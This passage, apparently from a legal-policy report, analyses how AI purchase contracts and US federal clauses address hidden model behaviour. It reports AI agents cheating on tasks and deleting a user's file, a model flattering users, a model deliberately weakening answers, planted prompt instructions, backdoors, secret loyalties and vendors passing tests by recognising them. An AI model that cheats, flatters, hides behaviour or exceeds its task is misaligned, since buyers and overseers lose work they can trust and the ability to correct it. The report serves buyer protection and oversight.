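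OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so small differences between models mean little. A model would score 0.8 per cent if it cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to result from the small number of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent, so a buyer cannot judge a model by its developer, and a vendor that moved customers from Neon to 3.8 Flash without telling them could make cheating much more common.

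*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the argument that such models will also do worse when more is at stake. This is plausible, but the benchmark covers only ordinary tasks. The rate of cheating on those tasks is reason enough for buyers to ask for disclosure.

### Three promises applied to these cases

We assume that a company subscribed to each product under a contract with three promises, all lasting as long as the subscription. The first is an absolute warranty that the product has no hidden behaviour. The second is a warranty that it has none that the seller knows of, or would know of after its usual release tests. The third requires the seller to notify the buyer before changing the model, the system prompt, the default settings or the routing of requests. Because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1 without such a contract, we assume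 that a reseller supplied it as part of a product.

| Case | Absolute warranty | Knowledge-limited warranty | Notice of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Breach, unless a readable prompt counts as disclosure | Depends on whether the employee's knowledge counts | Breach |
| Grok, May 2025 | Breach | Depends on whose knowledge counts | Breach |
| ChatGPT routing | Breach beyond "acute distress" | Breach beyond "acute distress" | Breach beyond "acute distress" |
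| Claude Fable 5 | Depends on whether the system card counts as disclosure | Depends on the same point | Probably no breach, if the card came with the new model |
| GPT-4o update | Breach | Probably no breach until 27 April | Breach |
| Claude Code | Breach | Breach for the two chosen changes, if undisclosed | Breach for any chosen change that Anthropic did not announce |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Breach | Probably no breach before CrowdStrike published | No breach |
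| Cheating agents | Breach, if undisclosed | Breach, if the seller's tests had shown it | No breach, unless an update changed the rate |

If the warranties covered only the product as it stood at signing, a customer who signed in January 2025 would have had no warranty claim over Grok's prompts, the GPT-4o update or the routing.

In the Grok cases, a contract that counts only what named executives knew would exclude what the employee behind the February line knew. A promise that nobody "acting for" the seller has given the model hidden instructions might not cover these cases either, because xAI could argue that someone who evaded its review was not acting for it. Safer wording would cover everyone the seller has given access to the prompt or the weights.

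With GPT-4o, a vague feeling among testers probably does not count as knowledge that the model flatters people. The words "would know after its usual release tests" do not help the buyer either, because those tests did not measure sycophancy. OpenAI did know from 27 April, so it would have been in breach for about two days, until it finished restoring the old version.

A reseller's knowledge can also change suddenly. Before November 2025, a reseller could honestly say that it knew of no link between political terms and insecure code in R1. After CrowdStrike published its findings, a reseller could perhaps still say so only if it did not follow security news. A buyer can prevent a reseller from relying on such ignorance by defining the seller's knowledge to include published research on the models in the product.

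The duty to give notice works well for most of these cases because a seller normally knows when it is changing something. But the three changes to Claude Code did not affect the API or the weights, so a duty limited to new model versions would not have covered them. xAI could not have given advance notice of a change that its managers did not know about, so a log that automatically shows customers every change to the prompt would have helped more. Publishing the prompts on GitHub comes close to this, although customers still have to trust that Grok runs on the published version.

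OpenAI believed the change in its GPT-4o update would be subtle, so telling customers only that in advance would not have protected anyone. Customers would also have needed access to the old version for a while.

Anthropic might have kept all three promises with Fable 5, even though it deliberately weakened answers, because it described the behaviour in a public document on the day of release. The buyer's lawyer would reply that a paragraph in a 319-page document hardly informs a customer, and that it does not identify the weakened answers. A contract can settle the first point by counting as disclosed only what the seller lists in the disclosure schedule, and the second by requiring the seller to tell the user each time the product deliberately weakens an answer. Within two days of the release, Anthropic agreed to do this, so other sellers can hardly call it impractical.

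No seller could honestly warrant that an agent never cheats, since even the best model on Gray Swan's list sometimes did. A seller could instead disclose the measured cheating rate for the version it supplies, promise that later versions will not exceed an agreed limit on the same test, and report any incident in which an agent damaged a customer's files.

### Behaviours that nobody has found

These cases do not show how common hidden behaviour is, because people found them in ways that would miss many others. Grok's users could read its prompt, and its answers about South Africa were too strange to overlook. The GPT-4o update reached enough people for them to notice a pattern within days. CrowdStrike tested political terms because, as it acknowledged, political biases in a Chinese model were fairly easy to anticipate. A tester would find it much harder to anticipate a bias towards one supplier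 of accounting software.

Fable 5's weakened answers might have stayed hidden for a long time if Anthropic had not written about them. They affected few customers, each of whom could have blamed a bad prompt or a hard problem.

Systematic searches can also miss cases. NIST used a tool to search transcripts of earlier agent tests for cheating, and had people confirm each case it reported. It warned that the tool could still have missed some, and that the figures reflect only what the tool detected and should not be read as absolute claims about any model.

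A vendor could pay for two independent audits of a product, use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many hidden behaviours remain undiscovered, and report that figure to its customers. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. If one team finds 10 hidden behaviours, the other finds 8, and 4 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which leaves about 6. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy cases, and it cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger neither team can guess.

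## What commercial AI vendors promise in their contracts

The large AI vendors do not offer their customers audits of that kind. Most business customers accept a vendor's standard terms online without negotiating. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not promise in their terms that a model is free of backdoors, secret loyalties or other undisclosed behaviour. All three also set much the same *liability cap* (the most a seller must pay under a contract), equal to the fees the customer paid over 12 months.

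### What the standard terms cover

In the version of its *Commercial Terms of Service* online on 23 November 2026, Anthropic warrants only that it has authority to make the contract and that doing so breaks none of its corporate rules. It also agrees to obey the laws that apply to it. The customer gets everything else "as is" and must judge whether an answer is fit to use.

OpenAI promised more in its services agreement of May 2025. It warranted that its services would materially conform to the documentation it gives customers or makes public. A customer could argue that this documentation includes a model's system card. If so, a false statement in the card about the model's behaviour would be a breach, but a backdoor that no document mentions probably would not be.

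A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The passages ConductAtlas quotes on updates and indirect losses match the older text. ConductAtlas also records that OpenAI still refuses to guarantee that "defects will be corrected".

Google Cloud, which sells businesses access to Google's Gemini models, warranted in its April 2026 terms that it had authority to sign and would comply with the law. ConductAtlas found a newer version, dated 12 October 2026, that extends the limits on use and the customer's duty to indemnify Google to cover AI agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, likewise make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf. Under these terms, a customer would have trouble blaming OpenAI if an agent deleted a file that another team was using,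 as one did in Gray Swan's tests.

Microsoft's standard customer agreement has long warranted the agreed service levels for hosted services, which mostly concern uptime, and capped damages at 12 months of fees.

| | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google Cloud (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranties | Authority to sign | Service materially matches its documentation | Authority to sign, compliance with laws |
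| Disclaimers | All other warranties, including accuracy | All other warranties, including accuracy | All other warranties |
| Malicious code or hidden behaviour | No promise | No promise | No promise |
| Notice of changes | None for model changes | If an update materially reduces functionality | 12 months before ending a service or breaking an API |
| Right to audit the model | None | None, but a yearly copy of security audit reports | None |
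| Liability cap | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees | 12 months of fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct | Indemnities, fraud |

OpenAI's audit reports cover the company's security policies, procedures and controls. They could help a customer judge how easily an outsider might get access to a model's weights, but an auditor can approve all of those controls without examining how the model behaves.

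None of the three companies gives its customers a malicious-code warranty, although software buyers have asked for one since the 1990s. Yet OpenAI requires something similar from outside developers who offer apps through its services. These apps must not contain "malware, viruses, surveillance, or other malicious programs or code", or deal with users in a deceptive or misleading way. The excerpted terms do not limit these requirements to what the developer knows. An app is mostly ordinary software, which its developer can read, so this promise is easier to make than one about a model. But many apps now contain models too, and their developers must accept the same terms.

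Google Cloud similarly promises more for software that customers install themselves. It warrants that its "Premium Software" will materially match the documentation for one year after delivery. The customer must report a fault within 30 days of discovering it, and Google may choose to repair the product, replace it or refund prepaid fees. These remedies would not cover the cost of a break-in, and the warranty would expire before a backdoor that stayed dormant for 13 months became active.

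### Updates that need no notice

The May 2025 agreement would not have required OpenAI to give notice of the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, because the update did not obviously reduce what the service could do. Google could substitute a new model without the 12 months' notice if the model accepts the same requests, because under Google's terms such a change does not break the customer's software. Google may also end a service without that notice if it replaces the service with a materially similar one.

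Business customers who use a model through an API can usually request a dated version of it. This protects them better than the notice terms do, provided the vendor actually serves that version.

A customer who objects after receiving notice of an update can only leave. OpenAI gave customers five business days to decide, then required 30 days' written notice to terminate. Unless the customer terminated "for cause", ending a contract early made the unpaid part of any minimum commitment due at once. If a company had committed to spend $1 million in a year and had paid $400,000 when an update removed a function it needed, it might have owed the other $600,000 immediately. The agreement did not settle whether leaving over an update counted as "for cause", so a buyer should have this clarified before committing to a minimum.

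### Limits on testing and publishing

Google Cloud's terms let customers run benchmark tests of its services, but customers "may not permit a third party to" run them. A customer may publish the results only if it includes everything needed to repeat the tests and allows Google to test the customer's own public products and publish those results. The terms do not define a benchmark test, so a search for a backdoor might count as one. An outside auditor would want Google's written permission before starting such a search, and a town without its own specialists could hardly test the model without an outside auditor.

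The requirement to publish enough for others to repeat a test is usually reasonable, because it discourages misleading comparisons. But it works badly for backdoors, because a customer that found one would have to publish the trigger, which anyone could then use against other customers until Google fixed the model.

Google restricts preview products even more. Under Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, customers may normally use them only for evaluation and may not disclose the output to a third party. A company testing a preview model could therefore be barred from showing the model's worst answers to an outside expert.

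Anthropic has no such rule on benchmarks. It treats a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information, which the customer may share. Like the other two companies, it bans reverse engineering. In May 2025, OpenAI defined reverse engineering to include trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services or systems, and separately banned bypassing safety measures. In 2025 a ChatGPT user discovered an undisclosed router by studying the service's technical data. A business customer who did the same might have broken these rules. Trying to make a model reveal its system prompt carries a similar risk.

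Liability was also uneven. A customer that broke OpenAI's usage rules could be liable for indirect losses, such as lost profits, up to the cap. OpenAI would not normally be liable for such losses from an undisclosed behaviour unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or failed to maintain the security measures it had promised. The security exception could help a customer if an outsider poisoned the model after getting past a control that OpenAI had neglected.

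OpenAI's agreement also barred each side from making public statements about their relationship without permission. A customer could probably publish a test of a model in general terms, but describing how the model had damaged the customer's own systems would be riskier.

### Deliberate wrongdoing and the cap

Anthropic stated in April 2026 that it had never intentionally degraded its models. A business customer could not easily treat that statement as a contractual promise, because under Anthropic's commercial terms, the terms and the policies they refer to are the parties' entire understanding of the service. Google Cloud's terms go further. Customers agree that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract and have no remedy for one, even if Google made it negligently, though Google remains fully liable for fraud.

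Anthropic lists no exception to its liability cap for fraud or deliberate harm, but the law imposes one. All three companies choose California law for most US business customers, and that law does not let anyone contract out of responsibility for their own fraud or wilful injury to others. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule also applies to clauses that limit damages for wilful injury. The court said parties may still limit damages for an ordinary breach of contract.

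If a vendor deliberately planted a harmful backdoor, the customer could probably claim more than the liability cap of a year's fees. The cap would normally apply if an outsider planted the backdoor or the model learned the behaviour in training. What the customer can recover therefore depends on proving who was responsible.

Customers may not hear about each other's cases either. Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Google's US customers go to court, but its customers in much of Asia and Latin America have to arbitrate, and even the existence of the case is confidential. OpenAI also bars class actions and most joint proceedings. If one customer proved that a model contained a backdoor, the next might have to prove it again without knowing that anyone already had.

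### Surveys and negotiated contracts

In 2025 Stanford's CodeX centre, which studies law and technology, discussed figures from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. TermScout found that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 per cent capped the customer's. It also found that 92 per cent claimed rights to use customers' data beyond what the service required, compared with 63 per cent in the wider software market. Anthropic and OpenAI are less typical, since both cap the customer's liability too and neither trains on business customers' data by default.

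These counts are of limited use for hidden behaviour. A cap of one month's fees counts the same as a cap of $50 million, and the counts do not show how many vendors promise anything about malicious code.

Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, so the best public evidence of their terms is what law firms advise clients to request, which is probably more than most clients get. Thompson Coburn's 2026 list for hospitals covers seven subjects. Of these, the three companies' standard terms partly cover legal compliance, performance and intellectual property. They contain no warranty on bias or on how the vendor trained the model, the two subjects closest to hidden behaviour. Vendors may find it easier to provide the logs, test results and system instructions that Morgan Lewis recommends requesting, because they already have them.

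Large customers in outsourcing often negotiate a *super-cap*, a higher liability limit that applies only to certain losses, such as those from a data breach. It is commonly a few times the annual fees. Lawyers could extend the super-cap to hidden model behaviour, but they would have to name that behaviour in the contract. A super-cap for "security incidents" might not cover purchasing advice that secretly favoured one supplier, because no one had broken into a system.

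Where a buyer writes its special terms also matters. OpenAI gave an order form priority over the rest of the agreement, and most later changes to the terms did not affect a form signed by both sides. Conditions printed on a customer's own purchase order had no effect. Google Cloud also ranks an order form above its main terms. Anthropic can update its terms on its own, and the changes normally take effect 30 days after it posts them, but any other amendment needs both sides' signatures. A buyer with enough leverage to add only one paragraph should probably ask for permission to have an outside expert test the model and share the results with the buyer. This is a small concession for the vendor, and without it the buyer may never learn that it has a claim.

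### Why vendors refuse absolute promises

Vendors commonly give three reasons for refusing to warrant a model's behaviour: its answers vary, customers influence those answers, and third parties supply part of what goes into the model.

Even if a coding assistant never writes the same program twice, its vendor can promise, and keep to, an upper limit on how often it writes insecure code in an agreed test, as it could for cheating. The vendor can also promise that particular words in the prompt will not raise that rate. CrowdStrike measured DeepSeek-R1 in much this way.

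Customers also shape a model by writing prompts, adding documents and fine-tuning it, so a vendor can reasonably refuse to warrant the results. But it can still warrant the model as supplied, and require a buyer making a claim to reproduce the behaviour at issue without its own additions.

The argument about other suppliers is stronger for some vendors than for others. Google Cloud offers more than 200 models, many of them from partners, and knows much less about its partners' models than about Gemini. A reseller knows even less about the models it sells. A model's developer relies on others mainly for training data, but it decides where to collect that data and how carefully to filter it.

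Vendors have already accepted a similar risk for intellectual property. Anthropic agrees to defend customers against claims that their paid use of its services infringes someone's rights, including claims about its training data. It cannot have read all of that data, and such claims can be expensive. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Its liability cap still does not apply to this indemnity, and OpenAI and Google also offer uncapped ones. The companies manage the risk with exclusions; Anthropic, for example, does not cover claims that arise from the customer's inputs, changes the customer made, or combining the service with other technology.

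The same exclusions would suit a promise about hidden behaviour, so uncertainty about the training data is a weak reason for refusing one. A better reason is that one backdoor could harm every customer at once. If it cost 1,000 customers $20 million each, few companies could pay the $20 billion total. Copyright claims usually arrive more slowly, and the vendor controls the defence. Some cap therefore seems reasonable for behaviour that the vendor neither planted nor could have found. This doesn't justify a cap of one year's fees, because fees depend on how much a customer uses the model, not on how much harm it could do.

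### How a cap affects the seller's decision to test

A low liability cap can also make it unprofitable for the seller to look for hidden behaviour. Suppose a model contains a behaviour that will cost a buyer $20 million, and the buyer has a 10 per cent chance of finding it and proving a breach. The seller can expect to pay $100,000 if its liability is capped at $1 million, and $2 million if there is no cap. A $500,000 check of the training data that was certain to find the behaviour in time would therefore save the seller money only if there were no cap.

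More generally, a check that costs *K* pays for itself when

*n* × *p* × *q* × *d* × min(*L*, *C*) > *K*

*n* is the number of customers affected, *p* the chance that the behaviour is present, *q* the chance that the check finds it, and *d* the chance that a customer proves a breach. *L* is each customer's loss, *C* is the cap, and min(*L*, *C*) is the smaller of the two. The example sets *n*, *p* and *q* to 1. The table changes one or two numbers at a time.

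| Situation | Seller's expected saving from the check | Does a $500,000 check pay? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $100,000 | No |
| $5 million cap | $500,000 | Breaks even |
| No cap | $2 million | Yes |
| $1 million cap, 50 per cent chance of proof | $500,000 | Breaks even |
| $1 million cap, 20 customers affected | $2 million | Yes |
| No cap, 5 per cent chance that the behaviour is present | $100,000 | No |

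If the buyer pays $1 million a year, a super-cap of five times the annual fees would just make the check worthwhile. Better audit rights could have the same effect if they raised the chance of proof from 10 to 50 per cent. A buyer that cannot get a higher cap might therefore bargain for better audit rights instead.

One check protects every customer who uses the model, so a large developer has more reason to pay for it than the first row suggests. The developer has less reason to check for a backdoor aimed at a single agency, because only that agency would suffer a loss. A low liability cap weakens the seller's incentive most in that case.

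In the last row, the seller has no financial reason to run the check, even without a cap. The buyer has one, because a 5 per cent chance of losing $20 million is an expected loss of $1 million, twice the cost of the check. The buyer would therefore gain by paying the seller the full $500,000 to run it. The contract would then have to specify the check and require the seller to give the buyer the results, as in a named-checks promise.

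The cap may be lower than $1 million, because Google Cloud bases it on the fees paid in the 12 months before the event that caused the claim. A customer paying $1 million a year in equal monthly instalments has paid only $250,000 after three months. Much of the $20 million loss may not be recoverable either, because Anthropic excludes lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying a substitute. These could be most of what a company loses after a break-in.

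The calculation also omits legal costs, which discourage small claims, and assumes that the seller could pay. A start-up with $3 million in the bank cannot pay $20 million, whatever its contract says. Insurance could make up the difference. An insurer might also require a check of the training data before covering the seller, but insurance without such a check would give the seller less reason to be careful. Cover may be hard to find because, since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies.

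For a well-known developer, damage to its reputation may matter more than any of this. If proof of a backdoor would cost the developer $100 million in lost business, a 10 per cent chance of that is an expected loss of $10 million, which clearly justifies the $500,000 check. Anthropic dropped Claude Fable 5's hidden restriction within about a day of public criticism, although its terms gave customers little basis for a claim. Reputation puts less pressure on a reseller that few people have heard of, or on any vendor whose disputes end in private arbitration.

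## United States federal terms for buying language models, 2025 and 2026

The US government is one of the few customers large enough to replace a vendor's standard terms with its own, and it began doing so for language models in 2025. It mainly wanted to keep political bias out of the models it bought. Some of its terms also help against other hidden behaviour, largely as a side effect.

In April 2025, OMB issued memorandum M-25-22, which sets general rules for buying AI and requires agencies to favour American AI and keep vendors from training commercial products on government data without explicit permission. On 23 July, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully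 and acknowledge uncertainty. Compliance with the second, *ideological neutrality*, depends partly on what the vendor discloses.

### When a partisan model is allowed

Under the order, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, except where a user's prompt calls for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could therefore sell an agency a model that leans towards one party's view of tax policy if users can easily find out about the slant, but not if the vendor hides it. The order directed OMB to let vendors comply by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results.

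This rule comes closer to banning hidden behaviour than any other general federal buying rule, but it covers only a small part of it. It does not cover a coding assistant that leaves flaws in an agency's software or steers the agency towards its maker's cloud service, because neither behaviour involves a partisan judgment. Nor does it cover a model that favours a political party because an outsider poisoned its training data, since the developer did not encode that bias intentionally.

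The exception for disclosed judgments is also generous. Any user could read the Grok prompt that protected Musk and Trump, so xAI could have argued that the judgment was "readily accessible", a phrase that neither the order nor OMB's later guidance defines. xAI would have found it harder to argue that the prompt met the truth-seeking principle.

The test is what the end user can find, which may differ from what the buyer knows. For example, a contracting officer may have a system card that the clerk using the chatbot has never heard of. A contract should require disclosure to both, because the clerk relies on the answers and the contracting officer decides whether to buy.

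### OMB's minimum and enhanced disclosures

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04), issued in December 2025, sets out how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must contain terms on the two principles. Where practicable, agencies should add such terms to existing contracts before extending them. National-security systems and free open-source models are exempt, though OMB encourages some checks on both. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.

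Every agency must ask the vendor for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Large developers usually publish the first three, so the agency learns little new from them. The request may still help the agency legally, because a vendor that submits a system card with its offer is making statements to the government, and the False Claims Act can apply if the vendor knows they are false.

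An agency may ask for enhanced disclosures if its planned use calls for them. These include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, the methods and results of bias tests, and any training done outside the United States. A vendor that did not develop the model may also have to disclose the prompts, fine-tuning and filters it added. An agency buying Devin, for example, could learn what Cognition had done to the models inside it.

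Another item on the list covers changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules. For DeepSeek-R1, a vendor's disclosure of such changes would have given a tester good reason to try coding prompts that mention political topics, as CrowdStrike did, even though the disclosure would not have mentioned insecure code.

OMB wants agencies' requests for extra information to focus on matters directly relevant to the two principles. An agency that wanted to ask whether anyone had searched the model for backdoors would need another basis for the question, such as its own security rules.

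OMB also advises agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data "such as specific model weights". This is reasonable for political bias, which a tester can usually find by asking questions, but access to the weights matters more for finding narrow secret loyalties, which black-box audits seldom detect. An agency could follow the advice and still ask for a hash of the weights, or for an independent examiner to study them on the vendor's premises.

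OMB acknowledges that what a reseller can disclose depends on "the willingness of the actual AI developer to collaborate". Agencies should take this into account when they apply the requirements, but they must still obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies. An agency would therefore be justified in rejecting an offer if the developer refuses to answer. If agencies instead accept blank answers from resellers, a developer can avoid awkward questions by selling through resellers.

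Finally, OMB tells agencies to identify the relevant requirements as *material* to eligibility and payment. This strengthens the agency's case for ending the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and makes it harder for the vendor to argue that a false disclosure did not matter to the agency.

### The Energy Department's clause

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, turns these instructions into a contract clause. The clause applies where AI is a predominant part of the purchase. For now, the letter excludes the contracts under which outside organisations run the national laboratories, which is a large gap for this department.

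The clause contains one express warranty, which is that the contractor developed and configured the system "using reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs". The department could check this against the contractor's records, but a reasonably designed process can still produce a model with a backdoor.

The duty of neutrality is stricter than the executive order's. The contractor must ensure that the model's default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint, unless the user explicitly asks for a particular perspective. Disclosing a slant or showing that nobody intended it is no excuse, so the contractor would be in breach if an outsider's poisoned documents had made the model partisan.

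The word "default" seems to cover a backdoor that slants answers when a prompt contains one rare phrase, because the clause makes an exception only for users who request a perspective. The department could argue that a user who triggers the backdoor never asked for a slanted answer, though a contractor might respond that a reaction to one rare phrase is not default behaviour.

The department has to rely on the disclosure terms for hidden behaviour unrelated to politics. The contractor must document "known limitations and failure modes". A coding assistant's tendency to write insecure code for federal systems would clearly count if the contractor's engineers had noticed it. On request, the contractor must also describe the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model, the adversarial tests done before release, and the monitoring done afterwards. If it has built on another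 company's model, it must explain its changes and their expected effect on behaviour.

The contractor must give advance written notice of material changes to the model's architecture, training data sources, safety policies or content filters that are likely to affect factuality, neutrality or safety. The list omits system prompts, although the clause mentions them elsewhere. Anthropic could therefore have introduced, without notice, the system prompt that limited Claude Code's messages to 25 words, unless the prompt counted as a safety policy.

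If the contractor does not fix a breach within a set period, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions or end the contract. It may also record the failure in its evaluation of the contractor's past performance. Agencies consult these evaluations when they award later contracts, so a bad evaluation could cost a company that depends on government work more than the withheld payment.

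### Three versions of the GSA clause

In 2026 GSA wrote clause 552.239-7001, which many agencies would use. It released the first draft on 6 March and, after heavy criticism, a second on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). The final text, in memorandum RGO-2026-01, took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted it as a *class deviation*, a departure from its normal regulations that it can use before completing formal rulemaking.

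Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, quotes the main changes in the final text.

| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows both principles | Contractor must ensure that it does | Reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Partisan judgments | No intentional encoding | Same, with examples of methods | Ban removed |
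| Disclosure | Existing documents on request, including on known biases | Documents on request, but no source code, weights or trade secrets | Documents and testing methods still available on request |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying one | Similar, with more flexibility in emergencies | Notice within seven days, for material changes with material effects |
| Government tests | At any time, with secret benchmarks | Same, but GSA must explain an adverse decision | Right to run automated tests |
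| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate terms for four roles | Terms for certain suppliers that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | Same | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Contractor pays, with no cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Cap of 25 per cent of the affected order |

The March draft contains no warranty that a model is free of hidden behaviour. Jenner & Block list no such warranty among the June changes, and neither Will nor Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports one in the final text.

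In one respect, the June draft came closest to covering secret loyalties. According to Jenner & Block, it named the ways someone might introduce ideological content, including training data selection, fine-tuning, system prompts and reference documents. These are also the main ways to plant a secret loyalty, so GSA could have extended the ban to undisclosed commercial or personal interests by adding a few words, but it dropped the whole ban.

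#### Known biases

The March draft had the best disclosure term for hidden behaviour. It required the contractor to provide, on request, documents covering known biases, "including commercial, political, or personal considerations, advertising, endorsements, or fraudulent/corrupt interests". This description would cover a model that secretly favoured its maker's products or chief executive.

But GSA asked only for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". If an engineer had noticed the bias and only mentioned it to colleagues in conversation, the contractor might have had no document to hand over. A vendor that preferred not to know about such problems could avoid recording them. The Energy Department's clause is better here because it requires the contractor to document known limitations. A buyer could create a good disclosure schedule by combining the March draft's list of interests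 with the Energy Department's documentation requirement.

Crowell & Moring explain that the June draft allowed contractors to withhold trade secrets. A vendor could claim that its training data and internal tests were trade secrets, though these are the records an auditor would most want to see. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that GSA deleted the list of unbiased AI principles, but that contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods related to those principles on request. The parties may well disagree about what these documents must cover.

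The March draft would also have given the agency answers to some of its questions about Devin. It required the contractor to disclose, within 30 days of award, every AI system it used, and required the product to record how and why it routed requests between models. Such a record would have shown ChatGPT's users in 2025 that an undocumented model was answering some of their messages. The disclosure should have been part of the offer, because after award it came too late to help an agency choose between vendors.

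#### Notice of changes and of faults already present

Under the March draft, the contractor had seven days to report a change after identifying that it materially increased bias, weakened safeguards or made outputs less truthful. The notice had to describe the change, its purpose and how the contractor had evaluated it. The final clause also requires notice within seven days, but only for material changes that have a material effect. The June draft, as Jenner & Block describe it, covered changes that *may* have such an effect. That wording was better for the buyer, because a vendor often cannot tell at first how much an update has altered a model.

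Seven days is also a long time for a hosted model. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users about two days after recognising the problem, so it could have met a seven-day limit without telling customers until the problem was over.

The March draft separately required the contractor to make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. An agency could then give both models the same 1,000 coding tasks. If the old model wrote insecure code in 10 of them and the new one in 30, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance alone. According to Zava, the final clause still provides for access to the new model and testing by the buyer.

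None of these notices clearly covers a backdoor that was in the model from the beginning, because discovering it does not change the model. A contractor might have to report the backdoor as a suspected security incident, for which both drafts allowed 72 hours. But a secret preference for the maker's cloud service would probably not count as one. Wiley Rein note that the final clause gives a contractor 72 hours to report a material violation of it, which helps only if the hidden behaviour violates the clause. A buyer should therefore require the contractor to report any undisclosed behaviour it discovers, whenever that behaviour began.

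The March draft also required the contractor to keep logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. A federal agency generally has six years to bring a contract claim, but if it noticed a pattern in its code after a year, the logs an examiner would need might be gone.

#### Testing by the government

The strongest part of the clause is the government's right to run automated tests of a contractor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", a phrase broad enough to include a search for backdoors. By comparison, Google Cloud's customers need the company's permission before an outsider runs a benchmark. According to Wiley Rein, the clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, so a vendor cannot use its standard licence to prevent the tests.

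GSA's March draft required contractors to provide interfaces for testing the same system that government users had. This makes it harder to pass the tests with one model and supply another, although a vendor could still try to recognise the tests. Secret benchmarks are a good defence because the vendor cannot recognise questions it has never seen, but they can be unfair to a vendor, who may lose a contract without learning what the model did wrong. The June draft struck a sensible balance by requiring the government to disclose the basis for a finding of bias before penalising the contractor.

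An automated test through an ordinary interface is still black-box access. An agency's order should specifically request raw text input and control over how an answer begins, which helped most in *AuditBench*. Otherwise, the contractor could plausibly say that the clause requires only its normal interface.

#### Suppliers that never see government data

In place of the June draft's four roles, the final clause has a single category of subcontractor, limited to suppliers that handle government data.

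If the maker of a coding assistant sends an agency's requests to a model developer's servers through an API, the developer processes government data, so the maker has to pass the clause on to the developer. The maker could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers. The developer would then never see the agency's data and would fall outside the definition, even though it trained the model and may be the only company that knows about a hidden behaviour.

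This limit makes sense for a clause about protecting data, since a developer that receives no data cannot leak it. But it excludes the company with the most useful knowledge about hidden behaviour. The contractor's duty to vet its subcontractors does not clearly extend to that developer. An agency should ask the contractor to investigate the developer anyway, for example by looking for published tests and scanning the downloaded files.

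GSA also distinguishes an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes only the weights, from a *fully open model*, whose developer also publishes the architecture, code and training data. Contractors do not have to pass foreign-control requirements on to the developers of fully open models. This makes some sense, because anyone can search published training data for poisoned documents. But publication does not prove that anyone has checked the data, and even its owner can miss poisoned documents. A model can also pick up traits from training data that looks harmless.

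The final clause does not normally apply when a contractor uses AI only internally. A software company could use a compromised assistant to write an agency's payroll program and deliver only the code. The agency would then have to rely on any malicious-code warranty that covered the program.

#### Suspension and the 25 per cent cap

The government may now suspend use of a model at any time, whereas both drafts allowed suspension until the contractor resolved performance problems. The change is useful against hidden behaviour because an agency that notices five similar flaws in its code can stop using the assistant that day, before it has investigated or proved a breach.

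The executive order requires contracts to charge *decommissioning costs* to the vendor if an agency terminates for noncompliance that the vendor did not fix in a reasonable time. These are presumably the costs of removing the model and the systems that depend on it. GSA set no limit on these costs in March, but under the final clause the contractor pays at most 25 per cent of the value of the affected order. If an agency orders $2 million of services and removing them costs $800,000, it can recover $500,000.

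The cap works badly for promotional prices. If GSA bases it on the order price, an agency that bought Claude for a dollar could recover at most 25 cents. A minimum cap, such as $100,000, would solve this without exposing small contractors to unlimited costs.

The cap covers only decommissioning, so its wording does not limit a claim for damage caused by hidden behaviour. But the agency would have to base such a claim on a broken promise, and the clause contains few relevant promises.

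### What industry objected to, and what GSA changed

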